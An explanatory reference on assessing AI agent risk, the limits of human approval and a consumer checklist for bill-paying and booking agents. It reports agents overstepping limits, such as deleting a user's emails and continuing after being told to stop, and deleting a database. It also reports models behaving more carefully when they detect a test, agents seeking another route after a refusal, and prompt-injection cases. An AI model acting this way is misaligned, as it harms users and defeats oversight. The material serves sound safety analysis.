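### How reliable is an agent that can do a day's work?

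METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests them on whole tasks, mostly in software. It measures how long people take to do each task, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete 50% or 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 14.5 hours 50% of the time and tasks of just over one hour 80% of the time. The next month, METR lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with the roughly fourteenfold gap between those two figures.

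Neither success rate would be acceptable for paying bills. METR's method fits a curve to the results, and extending the February curve to a 99% success rate gives a task length of about nine seconds. That number isn't a reliable estimate, because METR didn't design the curve for this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones, which the standard curve doesn't allow for. But the calculation does show that an impressive result at 50% is weak evidence of reliability at 99%.

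The estimates also depend on choices unrelated to the model. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal variation between people, could make the estimates 2.3 times too high or too low. The rate of improvement, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Assessors can therefore be more confident that models are improving than about exactly how long a task any of them can handle.

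METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

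The household agent does both kinds of work. Anyone can check whether it paid the electricity company the right amount, so an assessor can measure its error rate. The right savings account depends on when the family will need the money, and a poor choice might go unnoticed for years.

### Do assessors agree?

Even a careful assessment is of little use if another assessor would give a different grade. Early evidence comes from *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), for which the German organisation appliedAI classified 106 business systems under drafts of the EU's AI Act. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk but couldn't clearly classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Unclear cases arose in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, where a wrong classification could matter a great deal.

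The final Act is clearer in places, but people still find it difficult to apply. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of a large company an online tool that guided them through classifying an AI system. In the first group of 11, only half of those who later answered the question felt confident using the tool by themselves. In the second group, 21 of 67 people had trouble with particular questions, most often about whether other EU product laws applied.

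Schnitzer and colleagues noticed that people were more confident when a system had a clear purpose and struggled when it could do many things. Several also misclassified systems because they considered possible misuse when the question was about intended use. A general agent would make both problems worse. The study didn't measure how often people chose the right category or agreed with one another.

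*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) did measure agreement, but on a different job. Four raters independently sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into three categories. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.69:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the three categories had been equally common, a kappa of 0.69 would mean that two raters agreed about 79% of the time. The raters agreed most on paperwork requirements and least on requirements that involved identifying risks specific to AI. That is discouraging for anyone grading agents, because the work consists mostly of identifying risks.

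The largest attempt to classify real products under the final Act covers 628 German start-ups. In *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, five AI models voted on each product's category, and two human reviewers then checked the result. They couldn't classify 69 start-ups. The models' label matched the final one for 501 of the other 559 (90%).

That figure probably overstates how well independent assessors would agree, because the reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own. The reviewers moved 55 start-ups out of the high-risk category and none into it. The models may have found every high-risk product, or the reviewers may have been less likely to question a reassuring label. The institute doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed with each other.

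The study also shows why a short description of a product may not be enough to classify its risk. Software that predicts when a machine will need repairs may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine. A shift-planning tool may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers but high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. The reviewers had no official examples to help with such cases because they finished before the European Commission published its draft guidelines. The guidelines were more than three months late, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026).

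The institute classified 25.4% of the start-ups as high-risk and concluded that the Commission had been wrong to expect 5% to 15%. But the Commission's estimate was for individual applications, whereas the institute counted a start-up as high-risk if any of its products was. The start-ups had about four products each. If 7% of products were high-risk and they were spread at random, about 25% of start-ups would have at least one:

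1 − 0.93^4 ≈ 0.25

Both figures could therefore be right.

### Do the grades predict incidents?

Assessors could all agree on an agent's grade and still be wrong. A grade is useful only if agents with worse grades would cause more harm under the same safeguards.

The two recent schemes for agents may work, but neither has passed a test of whether it can foresee an agent's effects well enough to grade the agent. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* illustrates its scores with typical agents but doesn't compare those scores with incidents. Syed and colleagues say that their six-phase framework for developing agents, published in September 2026, has not yet been tested empirically, and that they assigned its severity ratings themselves.

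Counting the incidents in each tier is not enough to test a grading scheme, because an agent's grade determines its safeguards, which affect how many incidents it causes. Suppose that, without safeguards, Tier 3 agents would cause ten incidents in every 10,000 tasks and Tier 1 agents would cause one. If the stricter safeguards on Tier 3 prevented 90% of its incidents, both tiers would end up with one. Someone who looked only at incidents would conclude that the grades were meaningless, even though the agents in Tier 3 were more dangerous.

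Researchers could avoid this by counting what the agents attempted. If a bank's payee list blocks a transfer to a stranger, the customer loses nothing, but the attempt is still evidence about the agent. Researchers could also run agents from every tier in the same test environment, without the extra safeguards.

### From the test to real use

A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. It may then behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use, and the assessor will grade it too highly.

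A test can also overstate a model's danger. A model like Claude Mythos 5, which stopped in Anthropic's replays only when it was clearly on the real internet, could look more dangerous in an obvious simulation than it would be with access to someone's real bank account. An assessor who doesn't know what the model believed about the test can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

Tests also tend to be tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them as right or wrong. He compares different kinds of work, so his argument doesn't prove that METR measured its own tasks badly. But it is a good reason not to assume that an agent will be as reliable in a household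 as it was in a test.

Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent worked for weeks on a small test inbox before it started deleting messages from her real one. A larger test inbox might have revealed the problem, so assessors can best guard against such failures by making the test as similar to the job as possible, including in size. The household agent's test would need hundreds of old bills in different formats, some duplicated or forged, and a copy of the bank's website that can't send real money.

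### Harmless one at a time

Some effects wouldn't appear even in a perfect test of one agent. If the household agent moves $10,000 to an account that pays 4%, the customer earns more and her bank hardly notices. An assessor could reasonably give the agent a low grade for this task. The result could be very different if millions of agents did the same.

Banks can fund many of their loans with deposits that pay very little interest, partly because most customers don't get round to moving their money. The economist Torsten Sløk has warned that agents could remove this inertia. The National Law Review gives an estimate of $47 billion for the annual cost to banks, without naming its source. Paying 2.9% interest on the $1.6 trillion that customers of three large American banks keep in deposits earning nothing would cost about the same amount.

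The speed of withdrawals could matter more than the total amount withdrawn. A bank might have 500,000 customers with $10,000 each on deposit, or $5 billion in total, and hold $750 million in cash and assets it can sell quickly. If 5% of the customers leave over a year, the bank can easily pay out the $250 million. If 20% use agents that all move their money in one week in response to the same advertised rate, the bank has to pay out $1 billion. It would then need to borrow or sell loans in a hurry, possibly at a loss.

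Each agent has the same task and permissions in both cases, so assessing a single agent could not distinguish the two cases. The assessor would need to know how many customers use agents, whether the agents rely on the same model or list of rates, and how quickly they act. A bank knows some of this about its own customers, but a regulator is better placed to see the whole market. The National Law Review reports that bank executives have already raised the growth of agent transactions with the Federal Reserve.

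This movement of deposits is a forecast, and the banks' restrictions on outside agents make it harder to test. Banks could also respond by paying customers more, which would slow the withdrawals and might benefit savers. It would make little sense to put one household's agent in the top risk tier because of what a million others might do. A daily limit on how much money agents can withdraw from a bank would address the danger more directly.

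*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) raises the same difficulty for advanced AI models. Each company assesses its own systems, but society accepts the risk from all of them together, and it is hard to work out how they might interact.

### Agents that change after grading

A grade that was correct when assigned can also be wrong a few months later if the agent changes. ARC describes itself as a snapshot that may miss such changes. In one of its examples, an assistant that answers questions from a company's internal documents is in Tier 2. If its owner lets it remember users between sessions and gives it regulated data, it moves to Tier 3, even though its job is still to answer questions.

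The household agent could drift just as easily. The customer might start with an agent that only compares savings rates, connect her email in March so it can find the bills, and add a payment tool in July. Each change would seem small, but by July the agent would have all three properties that an unsupervised agent shouldn't combine under Meta's Rule of Two.

An agent can change without gaining any tools, because its provider may replace the model it runs on or its memory may fill with old instructions. According to Newsroom America, METR originally found that the length of task leading models could complete doubled about every four months. At that rate, leading models could complete tasks eight times as long at each annual review as at the one before. An agent that gave up when a website blocked it might find a way around the block by the next review.

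ARC therefore tells users to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change. That works only if somebody notices the change. A company can require approval for each new connection, but a customer who taps "connect" on her phone is unlikely to rescore the agent on twelve dimensions. The agent's provider could recalculate the grade automatically and warn her before a new tool raises it.

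### Rough grades or none

Supporters of grading can accept most of these problems and still argue that rough grades are better than none. Caputo and colleagues argue that even imperfect risk management could prevent serious harm, and that trying to set tiers shows where better measurements are needed. They want assessors to use numbers where possible and carefully chosen scenarios otherwise, and to repeat the assessment from before a model's training until after its release.

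The argument is strong because a grade doesn't have to be very accurate to improve a decision. Suppose 10 out of 100 agents are dangerous, and an assessor classifies 80% of the dangerous agents and 80% of the harmless ones correctly. The assessor would flag 8 dangerous agents and 18 harmless ones. If an organisation had the staff to supervise only 26 agents closely, it could supervise the flagged ones and so watch 8 of the 10 dangerous agents. If it chose 26 at random, it would watch two or three.

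But the same assessor would also pass two dangerous agents. If the organisation would otherwise have limited all 100 agents, but lifts the limits on the 74 that passed because of their grades, those two could do more damage than they could with the limits in place. Rough grades are therefore a good way to decide where to add safeguards, but a poor reason to remove one that takes little effort to keep, such as a list of permitted payees.

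Rough grades also work better for frequent harms than for rare ones. An assessor can estimate how often an agent will send a wrong invoice and check the estimate within a month. Nobody can do that for a leak that happens once in 10 million tasks, so removing the agent's access to the customer file makes more sense than arguing about the probability.

Researchers could test how far grading can be trusted in several ways. They could give the same 100 agents to five independent assessors and publish how often the assessors agree. They could also follow the agents in use and count both incidents and blocked attempts. If Tier 3 agents attempted something harmful once in 1,000 tasks and Tier 1 agents once in 10,000, 50,000 tasks in each tier would produce about 50 attempts in Tier 3 and five in Tier 1, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Grading the same agents again after six months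 would show how quickly grades go out of date. If a third had changed tier, an annual review would be too infrequent.

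## How much does human approval reduce the risk?

A person who checks each action before an agent takes it could stop even mistakes that nobody can foresee. How much this reduces the risk depends on how many of the harmful actions the person rejects.

### ARC, Bank of America and the European Commission

ARC gives an agent its lowest autonomy score if a person is involved in every action. That makes sense, because a person can prevent a payment they see beforehand but not one they read about in a log. But because a single high score sets the tier, the household agent would stay in Tier 3 even if its user approved every payment.

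Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in October 2026 that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a person authorises any money leaving an account, IBTimes UK reports. Liability for payments made by agents is still unsettled, and customers may be unable to trace money that an agent has moved, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). A record of the customer's approval would help to establish liability and trace the money, even if the payment was a mistake.

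Moynihan has also defended human involvement as a way to get things right. American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'* reports him saying, of the bank's own use of AI, that a person has to be in the loop for anything that takes real judgement because "the answer has to be perfect". This is a much stronger claim, since it depends on the person noticing the error. It also requires the approval to come from a person, and an agent with the customer's password might be able to press "confirm" itself. TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* reports that the bank has asked customers not to give their passwords to AI agents.

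The European Commission's draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk give human review almost no weight. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and an agent that ranks job applicants is still ranking them even if a recruiter approves the list. The Commission also notes that Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If adding a reviewer took a system out of the high-risk category, its provider would no longer have to ensure that the oversight worked. The one narrow exception is that a provider can cite people's role as evidence that its system only handles a procedural or preparatory task, or only improves work that a person has already finished.

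ARC and the Commission partly answer different questions, because ARC grades an agent with its reviewer in place and the Commission decides which systems need a reviewer. But anyone who wants to give an agent more access because a person approves its actions needs to know how well people judge those actions.

### What reviewers let through

Reviewers can fail because they tend to accept a machine's errors (automation bias) or because they lose attention as they answer one request after another (approval fatigue). Three experiments published in 2026 tested people on requests from AI agents.

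| Experiment | Reviewers | What they should have refused | Share they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command | 86% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 actions | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt that explains the consequence | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 actions | 24% |

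Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command, and 143 testers refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't explain why they missed about 83% early on, though it seems to explain the later decline.

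Anthropic used the study to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, such as letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people did. Without the phone call, the figure drops to 32%, but 12 people still let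 the agent read their bank transactions and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

People in a second group had fewer requests to judge but didn't judge them better. An AI model approved eight of the eighteen actions by itself and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far. People approved those seven 46.1% of the time, slightly more often than the first group did. This suggests that a shorter list isn't enough by itself. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, though, so cutting 200 requests to ten could still help.

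A third group wrote standing rules before the day began. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, which makes the comparison less reliable. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a customer's confidence in her own supervision is poor evidence that it works.

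The information in the approval request seems to matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it.

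They gave four groups of 20 people progressively more help:

- A short description of the action: people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests.
- The exact details of the action: 43.3%.
- The user's original instruction and a log of every earlier step: 32.5%.
- The same facts, with a sentence explaining what the action would do: 24.2%.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The improvement from the last step might be due to chance, because the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points had a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The better prompts also slowed people down and led them to refuse slightly more of the legitimate requests. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest explanation, compared with 16 seconds with the short description.

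The failure rate may be higher than 24% in ordinary use. Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to look for problems. The testers in Anthropic's study saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to what a household would experience.

### How people use approval in practice

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. They could still be reviewing carefully, because if only 1% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent asks them to approve before it starts. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because people may reject a plan when they prefer another approach, but the rejections suggest that users at least read the plans.

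Many users stop reviewing individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by their 750th session.

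Anthropic interprets this as a change of method rather than neglect, because experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. That is reasonable for coding work that the user can watch and undo. Interruption is much less useful against fast, destructive actions, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

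Uninformative prompts are one reason human approval can fail to prevent harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format it considers. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damaged or mishandled files, problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions.

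### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and 1% of them are harmful. The number of harmful actions that go ahead is:

requests × share that are harmful × share that the reviewer misses

A reviewer who catches 90% lets through 200 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.2 a day, or about 73 a year. One who catches 30% lets through 1.4 a day, or about 511 a year.

Now suppose that ten of the 200 requests are irreversible, and the agent asks for approval only for those. If the same share of each group is harmful, the ten include 0.1 harmful requests a day and the other 190 include 1.9. The table uses assumed costs of $500 for an irreversible mistake and $5 to fix a reversible one. Careful review takes 33 seconds a request, hasty review takes five, and the reviewer's time is worth $40 an hour.

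| Design | Irreversible mistakes a day | Reversible mistakes a day | Review time a day | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.10 | 1.90 | None | $60 |
| Review all 200, catch 30% | 0.07 | 1.33 | 17 minutes | $53 |
| Review all 200, catch 90% | 0.01 | 0.19 | 110 minutes | $79 |
| Review the ten, catch 30% | 0.07 | 1.90 | 1 minute | $45 |
| Review the ten, catch 90% | 0.01 | 1.90 | 6 minutes | $18 |

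Carefully reviewing everything prevents the most harm, but it takes almost two hours a day, and few people would keep that up. Hasty review of everything is barely better than no review. Carefully reviewing only the ten prevents as many irreversible mistakes as carefully reviewing all 200 and takes a twentieth of the time.

The ten-request design allows more mistakes in total than either way of reviewing all 200 requests, so it works only if somebody notices the reversible mistakes and can fix them cheaply. If fixing each one cost more than about $41, it would be cheaper to review all 200 requests carefully.

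The software also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Yan tested an AI model that sorted tools by their consequences, on a set of tools that included deliberately difficult cases. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. If the agent's software missed 14% of its irreversible requests, the careful reviewer would never see them, and irreversible mistakes would rise from 0.010 to about 0.023 a day.

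Ten irreversible requests in 200 may be a high estimate. In the same study of autonomy, Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions of its business customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, or fewer than two in 200. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, so a household agent that pays bills could have a higher share. A bank could lower that share by delaying payments to give the customer time to cancel.

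### Singapore's checks on the reviewer

IMDA recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting data, sending messages and making payments. It recommends the same for other high-stakes actions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For the most serious ones, an organisation can require the reviewer to write down a reason before deciding.

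IMDA then advises organisations to check whether the reviewers are doing their job, using three kinds of evidence:

- The override rate is how often a reviewer rejects or changes an action. A very low rate may mean that the reviewer is approving everything.
- Response times can reveal people who approve too quickly to have read the request.
- Comparisons between reviewers can identify someone whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

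None of these measures is conclusive. In the 200-request example, a perfect reviewer refuses two requests a day, or 1%. A reviewer who refuses 0.3% may be missing most of the harmful requests, or may be supervising a safer agent. Comparing reviewers with each other also won't reveal carelessness if they are all equally careless.

An organisation could measure the catch rate by planting harmless test requests that look dangerous, much as Anthropic did. With 20 requests, a reviewer who catches 90% would refuse about 18, and one who catches 30% would refuse about six. Unlike Anthropic's single test, this would show how well a particular person reviews a particular kind of request.

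IMDA also recommends that the system refuse an action if nobody is available to approve it. For the household agent, an unanswered request might mean a late fee on the electricity bill, which is usually better than a payment to a thief. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a person says no, so a person's refusal has to prevent the result as well as the individual step. If the user refuses a bank transfer, the agent shouldn't be able to make the same payment by card.

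### Approvals worth relying on

Approval can justify giving the household agent more access if the user has few decisions to make and a way to check each one. For example, if the agent asks to add a new payee for her electricity bill, the request could show that the account number came from an email on Tuesday and differs from the one she has used for three years. Before approving the payee, she could phone the electricity company on the number from an old bill. If the bank also blocked every payee she hadn't approved, she could reasonably let the agent pay the approved companies without asking each time.

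The same user would get much less protection from approving every click the agent makes, because by the hundredth request she might not be reading them. A message that said only "Pay electricity bill, $150?" would also protect her much less, because she couldn't recognise a doctored bill from it. An assessor shouldn't lower the agent's risk grade because of approvals like these.

Approval also does little to reduce risk when the approver can't see the mistake in the request. A recruiter who is asked to approve an agent's shortlist of ten can remove a bad candidate, but she won't notice that the agent ranked a good one fiftieth unless she looks at the other applications. Approving the list would make her responsible for a mistake she had little chance of finding.

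Banks and AI providers still have a reason to ask for such approvals, because a record of approval makes it easier to hold the customer liable. But if 86% of paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, a company that shows its customers similar prompts can expect many of them to approve dangerous commands too. Their approval would then be weak evidence that they, rather than the company, were at fault.

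## A checklist for everyday dealings with agents

This checklist is a short set of questions that people can ask once, before they connect an agent to anything. Few people will score an agent on twelve dimensions before letting it pay a bill, and many who have to approve every click will stop reading the requests. The checklist is this reference's own synthesis. No public body has endorsed it, and nobody has tested whether it reduces harm to the people who use it.

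### Before handing over a task

| Question | Why ask it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Can I state the task and its limits in a sentence? | The agent has to guess at whatever the instruction leaves out | Mixed evidence: clear limits held back some models in tests but not others |
| What can the agent reach? | It can't damage what it can't reach | Evidence, such as the database deleted at PocketOS |
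| What is the worst it could do with that access? | A small chance of a large loss can outweigh the time saved | Judgement: nobody has good figures for rare disasters |
| Can I undo it? | A mistake that I can reverse costs much less | Evidence: agents have deleted things their users wanted |
| Does it read material from strangers? | A stranger can plant instructions there | Strong evidence from tests of prompt injection |
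| Which steps need my approval? | People miss bad requests, especially among many routine ones | Evidence on the misses, judgement on which steps to choose |
| How do I stop it and withdraw its access? | It may carry on after I tell it to stop | A few incidents and a lot of official advice |
| Who pays if it errs? | The answer is often "me" | Published contracts, which courts have yet to test |

For household bills, the task and its limits might be: "Pay the electricity, water and phone companies by their due dates, up to $200 each, until 31 December, and ask me about anything else." The end date keeps the agent from treating an old instruction as current. Similarly, a columnist for TechRadar wants agents to ask every time, so that a remark from last Tuesday can't count as permission for a transfer today.

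Users shouldn't have to investigate what an agent can access. IMDA recommends that organisations tell them, at a minimum, what actions an agent can take, what data it can access, and what users are responsible for. If the settings and help pages don't explain this, users have a good reason not to connect the agent.

If the agent reads emails or web pages, its user should work out the worst case by assuming that a thief controls how the agent uses its access.

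Incidents that show the need for the question about undoing are easy to find. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) lists an agent that deleted emails and data on a hard drive. Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* describes a study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 20 researchers watched six OpenClaw agents and spotted about a dozen potentially dangerous actions, including deleting an inbox. Neither source gives a rate, but a user can back up her files without knowing one.

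A user should have a way to stop an agent that works even if it doesn't follow her instructions, since Summer Yue's agent kept deleting emails after she told it to stop. The user can withdraw the agent's permission in the account it uses, change the password or freeze the card, and she should find out which of these works before she needs it. Deleting the app may not be enough. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, PCPD (2026), treats uninstalling as a separate stage, in which the user stops the agent, saves any data worth keeping and then cleans up the system it ran on.

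A customer should assume that she will pay for any loss her agent causes unless somebody has promised otherwise in writing. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the lawyer Douglas J. Wood says that nobody can sue the software, so the customer's only remedy is to stop using it. That seems too pessimistic, because she may have a claim against the company behind it, but she would need proof of what she asked the agent to do. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises people to keep their instructions, spending limits and approvals along with their receipts.

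### Why email access matters more than it seems

An inbox holds private letters, but it is also a spare key to many other accounts, because of the way websites deal with forgotten passwords:

1. Someone clicks "forgot password" on a shop's website and types in the customer's email address.
2. The website emails a link or code to that address.
3. Anyone who can read the email can use it to choose a new password.
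4. The new password opens the account and shuts the customer out.

An agent with a web browser and read-only access to her inbox could complete all four steps. A thief could get it to do so by planting the instruction in an email. Permission to read her email can therefore let an agent act in her other accounts.

In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, names email first among the things people should be careful about handing over. His company sells products that address this problem, but anyone can reset one of their own passwords to see how access to email can open other accounts. Email alone isn't enough if an account has further protection, such as a bank login that also requires a code from an app on the customer's phone.

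Other people think the exposure is worth it. Chris Franco, who runs a marketing firm, told CBS News that he lets agents search his Gmail inbox. One of them organised his receipts and, within ten minutes, found several subscriptions he wasn't using. He accepts that the agents also see sensitive family matters.

He could probably have gotten the same benefit with less risk by forwarding his receipts to a separate mailbox that none of his accounts uses for password resets. The household agent's user can do the same with her bills. A folder in her main inbox would protect her only if she could confine the agent to that folder.

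### From the answers to a treatment

The same agent can deserve different treatment for different actions, so this checklist applies to one action at a time. The first line from the top that fits the action is the one to use.

1. Refuse if you can't state the task, can't find out what the agent can reach, have no sure way to stop it, or would break the rules of the service it uses.
2. Let it act freely if you could put the worst result right cheaply and nobody else would suffer.
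3. Let it act within limits if something outside the agent, such as the bank or a low balance, keeps the worst loss to an amount you could afford.
4. Let it act with approval if requests will be rare, you can check each one against information that didn't come from the agent, and it can't go ahead without your answer.
5. Otherwise give it read-only access, and refuse even that if a leak of what it reads could do serious harm.

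Limits come before approval because they work even when nobody is paying attention. How much someone can afford to lose is a matter of judgement, since $600 is a minor loss for some households and most of the rent for others.

The reason to refuse an agent when a bank's rules forbid it is self-protection, so it applies even to people who think the bank has no business forbidding agents. According to TechRadar, agents' payments can look unauthorised to a bank and lead it to lock customers out of their accounts. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #514* reports that Bank of America has also told customers who share their login details that they are responsible for whatever follows.

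A new agent should start under controls one step stricter than the rule requires, for example needing approval for actions it could later take within set limits. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly advises organisations to begin with "tightly bounded pilots using clearly defined tasks", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

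### The household-bills agent

The table compares the user's original setup of the household agent with a safer one for the bills, in which the agent can use only a separate $600 account at a bank that allows agents.

| Question | As she first set it up | With a separate bills account |
|---|---|---|
| Task and limits | Pay the bills and find a better rate; no limits | Three named companies, $200 each, until 31 December |
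| Reach | Inbox, full bank login, open web | A mailbox for bills and the $600 account |
| Worst result | A thief empties her accounts | A thief gets the $600 |
| Can she undo it? | Probably not | Probably not, but she could afford it |
| Strangers' material | Emails and any web page | Emails sent to the bills address |
| Steps to approve | None | Any new company, and any bill over $200 |
| How to stop it | Change her bank password and tell the bank | Withdraw its permission or empty the account |
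| Who pays | She does, under several large banks' terms | She does, up to $600 |

With the first arrangement, she should not let the agent pay anything, because her instruction sets no limits and her bank may forbid her to share the login. Even if the bank allowed it, a thief could take far more than she could afford to lose.

After the change, the rule gives a different treatment for each job:

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
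|---|---|---|
| Compare published savings rates, without access to her accounts | Act freely | The worst result is bad advice, which she can check |
| Read the bills and the balance of the bills account | Read-only | A leak would be unpleasant but not serious |
| Pay the three companies | Act within limits | The account never holds more than $600 |
| Pay a new company | Act with approval | This is rare, and she can phone the company first |
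| Move her $10,000 savings | Read-only | The agent would need her main login, so it could go ahead without asking |

The rule would allow the agent to set up the savings transfer if her bank could hold it until she confirmed it on her phone. But properly checking the new bank and account number might take her nearly as long as making the transfer herself.

For the first two months, she should also approve the regular payments. There will be only six, so she can compare each request with the paper bill. These checks would mainly catch set-up mistakes, such as an old account number for the water company. They are a weak test of reliability, because an agent that got one payment in three wrong would still have about a 9% chance of making six correct ones in a row.

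Matt Fredrikson, who founded an AI security company, suggested to CBS News that users ask their agents to summarize in plain language how they did a task. The summary could help a user find a misunderstanding, but she should compare it with her bank statement, since the agent could also be wrong about what it did.

### A restaurant-booking agent

Suppose the same user wants an agent to book dinner for four on Friday between 7 and 8, at a restaurant within two miles of home that offers free cancellation. These details already limit the task. The agent needs the open web and her name and phone number, but not her inbox, calendar or credit card.

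The agent will read restaurants' websites and strangers' reviews, where someone could plant an instruction for it. But it has so little access that the worst results are an unwanted booking and a few nuisance calls. Its user can cancel a booking, so the agent can book freely as long as it holds only one table at a time. If it reserved three and she forgot to cancel two, the restaurants would lose business.

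She has to check the booking site's rules first. On Resy, for example, she could lose her account for using an agent, so she should book the table herself.

How much she lets the agent do should depend on how much money she could lose. If a restaurant requires a card and charges $25 a person for a no-show, she could lose $100 on a table for four. She might accept that risk if her card company lets her create a card number with a $100 limit. A prepaid tasting menu at $150 a person would cost $600 and might not be refundable. In that case, the agent should find the table and leave her to check the date on the restaurant's page and enter the card details.

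In Britain she might have to approve the payment anyway. Downes explains in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, a guide for the consumer organisation Which?, that payment rules there require "active consent" at the point of sale. Downes recommends paying by credit card where possible, because under a law known as Section 75 the card company can be liable for purchases between £100 and £30,000. But nobody yet knows whether that protection covers purchases made within an AI platform.

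### When an agent makes contact

People also have to deal with agents they didn't choose, such as a shop's AI assistant or an automated caller. They can't limit such an agent's access to its owner's systems, but they can decide what to give it.

| Question | Why ask it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Has it said it is an AI? | An honest company has little reason to hide this | Law in the EU; judgement elsewhere |
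| Whom does it serve? | A helpful agent may be working for the seller | Suggestive sales figures |
| What does it want from me? | A harmless question needs less checking than a request for money | Judgement |
| Can I confirm the request another way? | A thief can fake a name, voice or phone number | Long-standing advice on fraud |

According to the European Commission, EU transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents meant to interact with people. A thief's agent may ignore these rules or follow them, so an agent that says it is an AI may still be dishonest.

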